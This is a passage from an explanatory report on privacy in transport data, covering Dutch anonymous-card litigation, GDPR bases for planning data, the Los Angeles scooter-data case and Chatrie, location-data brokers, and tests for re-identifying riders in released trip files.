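The Dutch system comes close for some passengers. In April 2025 the operators began to introduce a new card, the OV-pas. According to Keolis' *Privacy Statement OVpay*, passengers can leave the card unlinked to any person, and shops were expected to sell it for cash from early 2026. Translink can see the journeys made with an unlinked card but does not know who made them. Passengers who want the age discount on buses, trams and the metro must provide a name, date of birth and photo, so a pensioner who wants to stay anonymous pays the full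 fare. A forty-year-old who stays anonymous loses only some convenience. For example, the operators cannot block a lost card unless its owner has noted down the card number and verification code.

An anonymous card also gives less protection than its name implies. Its taps are still linked records, so they reveal a regular user's neighbourhood just as other riders' taps do. The operator doesn't hold the rider's name, but topping up with a bank card may reduce that protection.

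### The Dutch cases

Michiel Jonker, a train passenger from Arnhem, has been litigating in the Dutch courts for a decade over the extra cost of travelling anonymously. His first case concerned NS, the national railway. From 9 July 2014, NS gave holders of its off-peak season ticket their discount only if they checked in and out with a personal card. Before that, they had bought a paper ticket and shown it on the train with the season ticket. For example, if a passenger's off-peak journeys cost €20 a week at full fare and the discount is 40 per cent, she would pay €12 with a personal card and €20 with an anonymous one. Travelling anonymously would cost her an extra €8 a week, or about €400 a year.

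Jonker asked the Dutch data protection authority to act, and it refused. *Lawsuit over privacy discrimination OV-chipkaart at Council of State*, published by Privacy First, a campaign group that supported him, reports that the Council of State ruled on 20 September 2017 that the regulator should not have rejected the complaint without investigating it properly. The regulator's earlier studies had not shown that NS needed the personal card to provide the season ticket. Nor could the regulator infer the need from conditions that NS had written itself, since a company could then make any data necessary by demanding them in its terms.

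The judges did not rule that NS had broken the law. The regulator investigated and in December 2017 found nothing wrong, and Jonker appealed again. He also argued that each "anonymous" card is personal data because it carries two unique numbers, but the regulator rejected that complaint too. Both appeals were pending in May 2018. By then the litigation had set a standard of proof for the regulator but had not established a right to an anonymous card at the same price.

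His second campaign concerns international train tickets, for which NS counter staff began asking him for his name and date of birth in 2018. According to Jonker's *Massasurveillance in het openbaar vervoer* (2026), NS first denied that this was its policy. He secretly recorded a conversation at a ticket counter, and in May 2020 a letter from the company's lawyer indicated that the railways had chosen named tickets by 2018. In October 2025 NS told the regulator about a shared European database for checking tickets, the Electronic Ticket Control Database. The regulator rejected his complaint on 14 April 2026, and he filed a 116-page appeal the following month. Jonker calls the database mass surveillance and accuses the regulator of working for the railways. This is a litigant's account, and the railways can argue that names tie tickets to one traveller, since passengers can copy them on paper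 or on a screen.

The court will probably judge that argument by a test that the Council of State set out on 11 February 2026, in another of Jonker's cases, about a cinema that had stopped taking cash. Jonker (2026), in *Privacytoezicht gehoorzaam aan politieke signaalwerking*, quotes the ruling at length. It asks:

1. Does the organisation have a specific, explicit and legitimate purpose?
2. Does using the data achieve that purpose?
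3. Could the organisation reasonably achieve it in a way that is less harmful to the people concerned?
4. Is the intrusion in proportion to the interests it serves?

The regulator must examine an alternative more thoroughly the more precisely a complainant describes it, and must consider obvious alternatives even if nobody has raised them. The cinema had cited staff safety, which can be a legitimate purpose, but it failed at the first question because nobody had shown that its staff were in danger.

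In the same ruling, the judges rejected Jonker's argument that he had no true contract with the cinema because he could not choose how to pay. They said that buying a ticket still makes a contract, and that he could take the question of free will to a civil court. An operator that relies on contract therefore has to prove that it needs the data, but does not have to prove that riders had a choice, as it would if it relied on consent.

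### An opt-out, or a public task

Operators that cannot offer an anonymous card at an equal price can let riders keep their cards and withdraw their tap data from planning, as the Dutch transport companies do. For their joint statistical research, Keolis and the other companies rely on legitimate interests, both their own in running a better service and those of government bodies that plan public transport. They use only the tap data, without names or dates of birth, and passengers can object without giving a reason.

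Bank-card passengers might not find out that there is anything to object to. The privacy statement for travel with a bank card or OV-pas covers check-ins, fares and payments. A note to operators at the front, in Dutch, explains that the statement leaves out fraud control and statistics because each company should already cover those elsewhere, so passengers have to find a different document to learn about the research. According to the statement, people who do not want Keolis and Translink to have their travel and payment data cannot travel with a bank card and must buy another kind of ticket.

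An opt-out is not consent, because silence is not a clear action. An opt-out also cannot justify an unnecessary use of data. SNCF Connect's customers could object to the use of their titles, but the Court of Justice held that this was irrelevant to whether the company needed them. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 9 January 2025, C-394/23, Mousse* lists this among the ruling's main points. An operator therefore has to show that it needs linked taps before it can cite its objection form as a safeguard.

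To remove K7Q2's taps from the planning file, the operator has to know which card K7Q2 is. Destroying the key that links them after a week better protects riders from prying staff, but the operator can then no longer honour objections to the taps it already holds. A sensible compromise is to apply objections when taps enter the planning file and destroy the key soon afterwards.

Transport for London (TfL) does not rely on consent to use data for planning. In its privacy notices, it gives its statutory functions as the legal basis, chiefly its duty to promote safe, integrated, efficient and economical transport in the city. It used the same basis when it began recording phones connecting to the Wi-Fi in Underground stations in July 2019. In a four-week trial in 2016, TfL had detected 5.6 million devices on about 42 million journeys and found that people travelling between King's Cross and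 Waterloo used at least 18 different routes. Fare gates cannot show these routes because passengers tap only at the start and end of a journey. Posters told passengers about the collection, and they could opt out by switching off their phone's Wi-Fi, which left them without a connection underground.

Defenders of relying on a public task argue that it is more honest than claiming passengers have consented. They point out that Parliament gave TfL its job and that an elected mayor answers for it. Privacy campaigners reply that a broad duty to promote efficient transport could justify almost any analysis. They also have a point about the right to object. In general, an authority that relies on a public task must stop using a person's data when that person objects, unless it has compelling reasons to continue. For statistics, however, the GDPR lets the authority refuse if it needs the data for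 a task in the public interest. An authority could therefore lawfully refuse every objection to its planning work, so an opt-out that needs no reasons gives riders more control than the law does.

Planners have their own reason to avoid relying on consent, because the riders who agree are not a random sample. Suppose 100 of a network's 1,000 riders work at night. If 60 per cent of the day riders agree but only 30 per cent of the night workers do, the planning file contains 540 day riders and 30 night workers. Scaling the 570 up to 1,000 gives about 53 night workers, roughly half the true number, so the case for a night bus looks weaker than it is. Opt-outs cause the same error on a smaller scale, because fewer people opt out than decline to consent. An authority can check for the error by comparing the file with passenger counts on late buses.

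### Where consent works

Consent works well for data that an authority could never claim to need from everyone, such as GPS tracks from cyclists. Cities want to know which streets cyclists use and avoid, but cyclists don't tap in, and those who refuse to share their tracks can still ride. SimRa, an app from the Technical University of Berlin, asks cyclists to record rides and mark near misses with cars. The rides stay on the phone until the user decides to upload them, and the user can first cut off the beginning and end, which would show where they live and work. Users who upload a ride this way have taken a specific action and have seen what they are sharing.

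Planners can learn a lot from trips that people choose to share. In 2009, San Francisco's county transport authority released an app called CycleTracks, and its staff used the recorded trips to model how cyclists choose routes. They found that cyclists went out of their way to avoid steep hills and to use bike lanes, and that infrequent cyclists cared most about the lanes. The usable trips came from a few hundred people who owned a smartphone in 2009 and were keen enough to install the app, so planners can use them to estimate how cyclists weigh a hill against a detour, but not how many people cycle down a street.

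Strava, a popular app for recording runs and rides, gives planners totals of its users' trips by street through its Metro service. It includes users unless they switch off a setting, which yields far more data than asking them to opt in. But leaving a default in place is not consent under the GDPR, so Strava needs another legal basis.

Apps, unlike fare readers, are also subject to a rule in the EU's ePrivacy Directive. An app generally needs consent to read information from a phone unless it must do so to provide the service the user asked for. A journey planner can use a rider's position to find the nearest stop. If it also wants to store the track for the city's planners, it should ask separately and show the route even if the rider refuses. Using a single button for both would create the same problem as the ticket machine.

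### When the purpose changes

Many disputes start when a company finds a new use for data it collected lawfully. The principle of purpose limitation restricts such reuse. Under the GDPR, an organisation that wants to reuse data without new consent or a specific law has to consider how closely the two purposes are connected, what people would expect given how it got the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect people, and which safeguards it has. Companies skipped these questions in two scandals in Asia, and each scandal helped to change the law.

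JR East, the railway company that issues the Suica card in and around Tokyo, supplied the electronics company Hitachi with records from about 43 million cards without telling its passengers. In June 2013 Hitachi announced a service that would analyse the records for businesses near stations. JR East had removed names and telephone numbers and converted the card numbers, and it did not consider the remaining data personal information. The records still contained stations, times, fares, gender, and year and month of birth. After a public outcry, JR East apologised in July, let cardholders opt out, stopped supplying the data and appointed a panel of experts.

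Japan's law at the time had no clear category for records like these. A 2015 amendment created one, called anonymously processed information. A company may share this information without consent if it has processed the records to a set standard, so that nobody can identify a person or restore the originals, and publishes what kinds of information they contain. Recipients may not try to identify anyone. The amendment also led to a national privacy regulator with powers over all industries. JR East returned to the market in 2022 with reports on station use that contain only totals.

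In Hong Kong, a regulator rejected consent that customers had given by signing a form. Octopus is the card that most residents use on public transport and in shops. In July 2010 its operator admitted that it had sold the personal details of nearly two million members of its rewards scheme to business partners, earning HK$44 million since 2006. The details came from membership forms, not from card taps. Members had signed the forms, and the terms mentioned, in tiny print, sharing data with other companies. The chief executive had resigned by the time the city's Privacy Commissioner reported in October 2010. The Commissioner concluded that Octopus had collected more than it needed, including identity card numbers, had not informed members adequately and had sold the data without genuine consent.

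Hong Kong then changed its privacy law. Since April 2013, a company has had to tell people which data it intends to use for direct marketing and for what products, and obtain their consent, in writing if it plans to pass the data to someone else. Selling data without meeting these requirements is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The reform covers only direct marketing, so it would not have stopped a sale like JR East's, in which the buyer wanted to study crowds.

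### When coded records are personal

A European case has raised a more careful version of JR East's defence that data without names are not personal. After handling the collapse of Banco Popular Español in June 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. A lower EU court annulled his decision, and he appealed.

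The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 4 September 2025 that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone (*Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, 2025). If the codes effectively prevent a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient, but they remain personal for the organisation that can reverse the codes. The Court also held that the duty to inform people depends on the collecting organisation's position when it collects the data. The Single Resolution Board should therefore have told people about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The judges set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

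The ruling applies directly to a transport operator that sends coded taps to a consultancy. The operator holds the key or could obtain it, so K7Q2's taps are personal data for the operator, and it needs a legal basis for using them. It must also name the consultancy, or at least the kind of recipient, when it tells riders how it uses their data. JR East would have lost on these points, whatever Hitachi could do with the records.

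The answer for the consultancy depends on facts about trip records that did not arise in the bank case. Deloitte received scattered comments, but a consultancy working for a bus operator receives months of linked journeys, which can be recognisable even without the key. The consultancy should not assume it is outside the law just because it never received the card numbers.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, took the same approach in draft guidelines on anonymisation issued on 7 July 2026. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, under the draft, one dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the public could comment until 30 October, so the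 text may still change.

The European Commission wanted to go further and write a version of this into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would have added that information does not become personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. This would have strengthened a consultancy's argument that the GDPR did not apply to its use of coded taps. Supporters think the change spells out what the Court had already decided. Opponents fear that companies would split data and keys between them to escape the law. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EDPS, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

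The member states have sided with opponents of the new definition of personal data. A draft dropped it in February 2026, and in October the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, agreed a position that keeps the present definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. In the European Parliament, Marina Kaljurand, one of the two lawmakers leading work on the proposal, also wants to keep the present definition, according to *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026).

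Negotiations between the three institutions had not begun by 23 November 2026. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, reports that the responsible commissioner hopes for Parliament's position in the first quarter of 2027, but an adviser in Parliament expects it to take longer. An authority signing a contract with a data analyst today should therefore use the existing definition, as the Court interpreted it in 2025.

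The Council's text would also relax the rule on reading information from phones. According to White, the cases in which companies would no longer need consent include providing a service, measuring audiences and keeping a device secure. None of the cases White lists obviously covers collecting location tracks for planners.

### The United States and Australia

American transit agencies do not have to choose a legal basis, because the United States has no general federal privacy law. The Privacy Act of 1974 covers federal agencies, not city bus operators. Some state laws fill part of the gap. California forbids transport agencies to sell personally identifiable information about people who subscribe to electronic toll or fare systems, whereas an operator in the EU could sell such data with valid consent.

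The US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records. But American courts have traditionally given less protection to information that people voluntarily give a company, and in 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a scooter rider's challenge to Los Angeles's collection of trip data. A European court would not treat renting a scooter as consent to every later use of the rider's data.

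In Australia, state privacy laws govern most public transport. An organisation may collect the personal information that its functions require and use it for the purpose for which it collected the information. It may use the information for another purpose if, for example, the person has consented, or if the new purpose is related to the original one and the person would reasonably expect the use. Victoria's regulator found that the release of Melbourne's smart-card data went beyond the original purpose.

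A dispute in New South Wales resembled Jonker's first case. Nigel Waters, a privacy advocate, objected that he could get the concession fare for older passengers only with a registered Gold Opal card, which recorded his journeys under his name. In 2018 a tribunal decided that the state's transport authority had collected his travel history without needing it, and the authority appealed.

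## Obtaining trip data from ride-hailing, scooter and location-data companies

A transport authority that runs its own buses can tell riders how it uses their smart-card data, but people who hire a scooter or a car through an app deal with a company instead. To plan for those trips, a city can make data sharing a condition of the company's permit, which lets the city decide which data it receives. It can also buy trip estimates from a firm that collects positions from phones, but then it often cannot find out whose phones the data came from or what their owners agreed to.

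### What a scooter operator sends

Companies began leaving rental scooters on the streets of Los Angeles in 2017, and the city responded in 2018 with a permit scheme that required operators to report their vehicles' movements through the Mobility Data Specification (MDS). MDS is a common format and set of connections through which a company's computers send data to a city's. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT) created it, and the Open Mobility Foundation, a non-profit body of cities and companies, took it over in November 2019. Many other cities use it. MDS also covers hired bicycles, mopeds, shared cars and delivery robots, according to Iteris' *Mobility Data Specification*.

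Suppose the invented rider from Mill Lane goes to the hospital by scooter. Under the Los Angeles rules the city would receive this:

| Item | Invented record | When the city receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Scooter 118 and its operator | At once |
| Start | Mill Lane, 12:10 | At once |
| End | Hospital, east gate, 12:22 | At once |
| Route | Positions along the way | Within 24 hours |
| Rider's name or account | None | Never |

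Unlike taps on one smart card, the record is not linked to the same person's other trips, because it contains no code for the rider. The vehicle number links it only to scooter 118's next trip, which somebody else will probably take.

Satellite positioning in a city is usually wrong by several metres, which is still close enough to show which building a rider stopped at. Critics of the system have complained that it locates scooters to within 1.11 centimetres, but that figure comes from the number of decimal places in the coordinates.

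Cities use the data for day-to-day fleet management, planning and enforcing their rules. The uses listed by the US National Academies include checking how heavily vehicles are used, whether companies respect fleet caps and no-parking zones, and which districts have too few or too many vehicles. Planners also study where demand is and which streets and parking places riders use.

### Why cities want it and why critics object

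The city argues that companies will fill the pavements with scooters if left alone, because an operator gains on its rivals by having more scooters within reach of each customer. *Answering Brief* (Feuer, Kenealy and colleagues, 2021), the city's defence of the scheme in court, points out that operators already track every scooter to bill riders and recover vehicles. The city is therefore asking for data that already exist, and it does not have to rely on a company's word for how many scooters are on a street.

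Critics object mainly to the trip data. The ACLU of Northern California's *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation (Data Surveillance)* gives the example of a ride from a house to a therapist's office or an abortion clinic. Anyone who knows who lives in the house can identify the rider and guess the reason for the trip. The group also warns that others could steal the data or obtain them by subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. In Illinois, a man under a restraining order subpoenaed his former wife's toll-road records and used them to follow her family's movements. In Chicago, injury lawyers subpoenaed the city's scooter database after a hit-and-run.

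Albert and Kortz (2021), lawyers for seven technologists and planners, one of whom managed Austin's scooter data, argue in *Brief of Amici Curiae Seven Data Privacy and Urban Planning Experts* that the data are more detailed than the city needs for most of its purposes and perhaps too imprecise for the rest. A fleet cap requires only a count of parked scooters, not trip data. The strongest case for live positions is a scooter blocking a wheelchair ramp, which the city wants moved immediately, but an error of several metres can put the scooter on the wrong side of the pavement. The trial judge conceded that the city had not explained why it needed precise routes, but she thought it self-evident that they would help.

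### *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation*

Justin Sanchez rode scooters to work, to friends and to local shops. In June 2020 he sued the city, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. He relied on the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and on *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 ruling on police access to phone location records. His argument had five steps:

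1. People reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their physical movements, even on public streets. The Supreme Court said so in *Carpenter*.
2. LADOT collects the precise start, end and route of every scooter trip and keeps them, so officials can look back in time.
3. With a little other information, anyone who holds these records can work out who took a trip.
4. Riders do not lose their privacy because the operator also has the records. In *Carpenter* the justices refused to treat phone locations as something people had freely given away.
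5. Collecting the records is therefore a search. It is unreasonable because the city collects everyone's trips without a warrant, any prior review or a real need.

Feuer and colleagues replied that the data described a company's scooter, not its rider. They argued that a taxi passenger has no privacy in where the cab picks up and drops off. Officials might deduce who was riding, but Feuer and colleagues quoted a 2001 Supreme Court opinion that "an inference is not a search". They added that nobody had made such a deduction about Sanchez, so he had suffered no injury and could not sue. They also argued that he had given up any privacy he might have had by sharing his position with the operator.

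Their last defence was that tracking rental scooters was reasonable even if it counted as a search. An appeals court in Chicago had let the city of Naperville collect readings from smart electricity meters, which can show what people do inside their homes. If that was reasonable, they argued, so was tracking scooters on public streets.

Judge Dolly Gee dismissed the case in February 2021. According to the Los Angeles news site LAist (2021), she held that the data collection was not a search, and that if it were, it would be a justified administrative search, intended to regulate an industry and not to catch criminals.

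In May 2022, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in *Justin Sanchez v. Ladot*. Judge Andrew Hurwitz (2022) wrote for a unanimous panel. The judges let Sanchez sue because he claimed that collecting the data itself violated his rights, whether or not anybody later analysed it. But they rejected the fourth step of his argument, citing the third-party doctrine, under which people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to somebody else. Sanchez knew that the operator had to track his ride to charge him, and he had attached to his complaint a Lyft privacy policy that mentioned sharing location data with the authorities to comply with local law.

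Hurwitz also explained why scooters differ from phones. A phone goes everywhere with its owner and constantly reports its location, while the scooter data cover separate trips, and a regular rider may use a different scooter each time. People can also take part in modern life without using a scooter. Since the panel found no search, it did not decide whether such a search would be reasonable.

Sanchez also sued under California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which restricts how state and local bodies obtain information from electronic devices. The judges held that the act gave him no right to bring such a suit. The state's attorney general can bring one, so it remains open whether LADOT complied with the act.

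### Were the data anonymous?

Gee had called the data anonymous, as had the Ninth Circuit in its May opinion. The court's amended opinion of 8 July, *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), replaced the passage about anonymous data and inference but left the result unchanged.

The seven experts had argued that the word was wrong. Albert and Kortz explain that an observer who notes a scooter's brand, location, direction and time of travel can usually find the trip in the data, because two riders rarely match on all four. Security and doorbell cameras routinely record these details. After a bank robbery in Austin, police used security footage to identify the brand of the robber's scooter, found out which vehicle it was, and subpoenaed the company for the account holder's name. Another specialist combined scooter data with public maps and found a midday trip from a high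 school to a block with a Planned Parenthood clinic.

These examples show that someone can tie a single trip to a person, and by that standard the data are not anonymous. The experts' claim that a rider's trips are easy to link together is less convincing, because it relies on research on phone records, in which all of one person's positions already share an identifier. Scooter trips share no such identifier, so matching one trip to a person does not automatically reveal the others. An analyst would have to infer the link from habit, such as trips that leave the same corner for the same office at 8:10 every weekday. That will work for a commuter on a quiet street but not outside a busy station.

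### What *Chatrie* changes

Four years later, the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* weakened the reasoning behind the scooter ruling. Police investigating a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant ordering Google to list the phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google sent coded positions for 19 phones, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. On 29 June 2026 the justices held, six to three, that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search. They left a lower court to decide whether the warrant made the search lawful.

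The Ninth Circuit had contrasted a single scooter ride with months of phone records. In *Chatrie*, the government made a similar argument about two hours of data, and Justice Elena Kagan rejected it for the majority. She wrote that a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic is private even if it takes only an afternoon. The Ninth Circuit had also held that Sanchez chose to share his position each time he rented a scooter. Chatrie had switched on an optional Google service, but Kagan answered that almost everything people do on a phone involves such a choice. She did not exempt the first two lists, although they contained no names.

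The cases still differ in other ways. The *Chatrie* ruling is about police and phone records, which Kagan compared to a personal journal that the user can consult and edit. Few people think of a scooter company's trip log that way. People also carry their phones indoors, while scooters stay on the street. The justices did not mention *Sanchez*, and they left the third-party doctrine in place for bank records and dialled numbers. State courts still apply it to other digital data. William Fallon, a lawyer, cites a 2025 Pennsylvania case that denied privacy protection for ordinary Google searches. But Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, predicted that the new ruling's limits would soon fade.

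*Sanchez* therefore still binds federal courts in the western states, but a new plaintiff would have a better case than Sanchez had, especially if the operator drew positions from the rider's own phone. Albert and Kortz say scooter companies regularly do this to correct errors in the vehicle's readings, and Sanchez lost before he could find out whether the Los Angeles operators did. Ride-hailing records are closer to the facts of *Chatrie*, because the app runs on the passenger's phone throughout the trip.

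If a court did find a search, it would then have to decide whether the search was reasonable, a question the Ninth Circuit left open. Naperville won on that point partly because it took readings at long intervals and did not give them to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if a city collected data more often or shared it more freely. A city that wants its permit condition to survive should collect less detail and deny the police access now, instead of relying on the 2022 ruling.

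### New York asks for the drop-off

New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission, which licenses ride-hailing companies, already received the time and place of each pick-up. In February 2017 it voted to require the time and place of each drop-off as well. One reason was that the commission limits how long drivers may carry passengers in a day, to keep tired drivers off the road, and it could not check compliance without knowing when trips ended.

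Uber objected that the city would be able to see where each passenger went, and offered to report the duration of each trip instead. Privacy groups also opposed the rule, and could point to taxi records that the city had released in 2014 with codes that outsiders quickly reversed. Uber's offer would have been enough for the safety rule, because a trip from 14:05 to 14:31 adds 26 minutes to the driver's day wherever the passenger gets out.

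But the commission had wider uses in mind, and some of them do depend on destinations. To tell whether ride-hailing is drawing passengers from a subway line, a planner must know roughly where they were going. The commission's published trip files show pick-ups and drop-offs by zone, with about 260 zones in the city. Researchers have used these files extensively, which suggests that zones would serve most planning purposes. Since 2019 the city has also set a minimum payment to drivers based on each trip's distance and duration, neither of which requires an address.

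Companies have commercial reasons to resist such rules, since trip records would show a rival where their customers are. They also have a constitutional argument that riders lack, because the records belong to the company and a demand for them can be a search of the company. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral party review the demand before they complied. A federal judge relied on similar reasoning in 2019 to block a New York law requiring Airbnb to hand over data about its hosts every month.

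Uber's scooter business, Jump, had resisted the Los Angeles data rules since joining the city's pilot (LAist, 2020). Uber took the dispute to federal court in March 2020. It transferred Jump to its rival Lime that May, before any judge had decided whether the company had stronger rights than its riders.

### From a phone app to a planning product

A city that buys data does not need to win such arguments, because nobody is compelled to provide anything. Sellers say instead that the phone owners agreed. Whether they did depends on a chain with several links:

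1. A person installs a weather app, and the phone asks whether the app may use its location. She agrees, because she wants the forecast for her street.
2. The app contains a piece of software supplied by a location broker, which sends the broker her position and her phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Or the app sells advertising space by auction, and each request for bids shows her position to many companies at once.
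3. The broker merges the positions from many apps and sells them.
4. An analytics company buys the file and builds a location panel from it.
5. A transport authority buys the result as a map or a table of trips between districts.

The person made one decision, about a weather forecast, before her data was passed on. Valid consent has to be specific and informed, but neither the companies that later received her data nor the authority ever spoke to her. Each company relies on the previous company's promise that she agreed, and the authority relies on the promise of the company that supplies it.

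The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has found several of these promises worthless. In January 2024 it announced its first ban on selling sensitive location data, against the broker X-Mode Social and its successor Outlogic. The FTC alleged that X-Mode had not checked whether the apps supplying its data had obtained informed consent, and had not told users of its own apps that government contractors were among the buyers. The order requires the company to check its suppliers, stop selling data on visits to places such as clinics, churches and shelters, and delete old data unless it obtains consent or makes the data impossible to trace to a person.

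Later that month the agency barred another company, InMarket, from selling any precise location data. InMarket had asked users of its shopping apps for their location, citing reward points and reminders, without telling them it would also use the data for advertising profiles.

In December 2024 the FTC acted against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, and it made both orders final in January 2025. It alleged that Gravy kept using location data after learning that people had not given informed consent, and sold lists based on health and religious activities. It also alleged that Mobilewalla collected location data from advertising auctions, including those where it did not win the ad space. Hackers broke into Gravy in January 2025 and leaked files that pointed to thousands of popular apps. Some of the apps' developers said they had never heard of Gravy, and if so, their users cannot have agreed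 to share data with it.

These cases were settled, so no court tested the allegations, and none of the orders is aimed at transport planning. They still matter to planners because a planning product is lawful only if the data behind it was lawfully supplied. The ban on sensitive-location data can also leave gaps in the product. If a broker removes every visit to a medical facility, an authority studying bus services to a hospital will be missing patients' trips and may not know it.

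Some states have gone further. Maryland's privacy law, in force since October 2025, forbids companies to sell precise location data about a person even with consent, and Oregon has had a similar ban since January 2026. Both states still let companies sell totals, such as the number of trips between districts, but analytics companies will find it harder to buy the location data they use to calculate them.

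### Portland and Replica

Three public bodies in the Portland area agreed to try a product from the company Replica, and sought to check it before relying on it. They were the regional government Metro, the city's transportation bureau and the transit agency TriMet, and the contract was worth nearly half a million dollars. Replica, which grew out of Sidewalk Labs, the city-technology arm of Google's parent company, uses phone positions, census figures and other sources to build an artificial population whose simulated trips resemble real travel.

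The agencies ended their contract with Replica by early 2021. They had wanted to test how accurate the trips were and how well the method protected people's privacy, but could not agree with Replica on how much data it should disclose for the tests. Local campaigners had also questioned where the phone data came from.

The disagreement is hard to avoid when an authority buys location data. If the seller opens its source files, it exposes the people in them to one more organisation, but if it doesn't, the buyer has to take the data's accuracy and privacy on trust. The authority can test accuracy without seeing anyone's phone records by comparing the product with its own passenger counts. To check the rest, it needs an auditor whom both sides accept. Before it pays, it should name the auditor in the contract and include a list of the apps and the wording their users saw.

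### Asking for less

With a permit condition, the city can choose a smaller request from the start. The easiest way to find it is to begin with the decision the city has to make:

| The city wants to | It could ask for | Trips it would see |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce a fleet cap | Parked scooters per district, each hour | None |
| Enforce a no-parking zone | An alert when a scooter stops inside it | Only those ending there |
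| Choose streets for bike lanes | Monthly counts by street | None |
| Limit drivers' hours | Trip times for each driver | Times, without places |
| Follow up a crash | The record of one vehicle, on request | One |

Delaying the data is the mildest change. If trip ends reach the city a day late, an employee cannot use them to find out where a former partner is tonight, but he can still look up where she went last Tuesday. Los Angeles delays the route but not the two ends, which are the most revealing part. Delaying the ends instead would not hinder planners, because studies of demand use data from past months anyway.

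A company can reveal less about riders if it keeps the trip records, runs the city's calculation itself and returns only the result. By 2021 the Mobility Data Specification offered a version of this, in which operators report that a vehicle has entered or left an area the city has drawn, without sending its exact position. However, the city must know its questions in advance. If it later wants to know how many riders crossed a bridge last summer, and nobody drew a boundary there, it has to ask the company to go back to its records.

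The operator also reports on its own compliance. Suppose the cap is 500 scooters in the centre and an operator reports 480. To check, inspectors could count its scooters on a random tenth of the streets. If the report is true, they should find about 48, with a margin that depends on how unevenly the scooters are spread. If they find 75 two weeks in a row, the city has grounds to demand the full records for that period. Such checks cost little and involve no rider's data.

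The remaining option is to put an independent body between the companies and the planners. When Seattle admitted dockless bike companies in 2017, it had them send trip data to a research group at the University of Washington, which held the records and produced the analyses the city needed. City staff therefore had no trip records they could misuse, and the companies did not have to reveal business information to rivals. Because the intermediary keeps the trip records, it can also answer questions that nobody foresaw.

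Using an intermediary such as a university moves the risk without removing it. The university can be hacked or subpoenaed instead of the city, and a public university may have to answer open-records requests, as a city does. It needs its own deletion dates and rule for police requests. It also needs funding that depends on neither the city nor the operators, since an analyst paid by the operators would have the same reason as they do to report 480.

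## Testing whether riders can be re-identified

A city that has gathered trip records often wants to pass some of them on, to a consultancy, a university or the public. Before that happens, somebody has normally replaced the card numbers with codes and declared the file safe. The authority can check that claim while it still controls the file, by trying to find riders in it. Four tests cover the main ways in which outsiders have succeeded:

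| Test | What it finds out | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the code | Whether an outsider can turn codes back into card numbers | The format of the original numbers |
| Measure unicity | How many known trips single out one card | The file |
| Relink the trips | Whether an outsider can regroup one person's trips after the codes are gone | The file, with the codes kept back as an answer key |
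| Match two datasets | Whether an outsider can pair cards with phones | Other location records of the same people |

The quickest re-identification test takes an afternoon and the slowest takes weeks. If a file fails an early test, there is little point in running the later ones.

### Reversing the code

In March 2014 New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission gave Chris Whong, a data analyst, the records of about 173 million taxi trips made in 2013, in response to his freedom-of-information request. Each row contained the time and coordinates of the pick-up and drop-off, the fare and the tip. It also contained a code for the driver's licence number and a code for the taxi's medallion number, which appears on its roof, sides and plates. Whong put the files online for anyone to download.

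The commission had made the codes with MD5, a hash function. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and always the same string for the same text. Nobody can easily calculate backwards from the string. The software developer Vijay Pandurangan looked into one driver who seemed to be doing an incredible amount of business, and recognised that driver's code as the hash of the single digit 0. The busy driver was a data error, but the discovery showed him how to undo all the other codes without calculating backwards:

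1. List every number that could exist. Licence numbers have six digits, or seven beginning with 5, and medallion numbers follow three short patterns, such as one digit, one letter and two digits. That makes about 22 million possibilities.
2. Hash all of them, which took less than two minutes.
3. Look up each code in the resulting list and read off the number beside it.

Pandurangan decoded the whole file within an hour, using about ten computers. Public records link licence numbers to names, so anyone could have added up a named driver's takings or guessed where he lived. The French regulator CNIL later used New York taxi trips to experiment with anonymisation, but avoided this release because of the hashed medallions, as Toubiana (2017) explains in *CabAnon*.

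The hashes in the New York taxi data could be reversed because there were so few possible inputs. Gawker's *Public NYC Taxicab Database Lets You See How Celebrities Tip* blames MD5 for being "notoriously weak", but a modern hash function would have failed too. Many fare cards have the same problem. The invented card 6041 7723 has eight digits, so there are 100 million possible numbers, which would take about nine minutes to hash at Pandurangan's speed. A bank card has sixteen digits, but the first six identify the issuer and the last is calculated from the others. That leaves a billion possibilities for each issuer, which would take about an hour and a half to hash.

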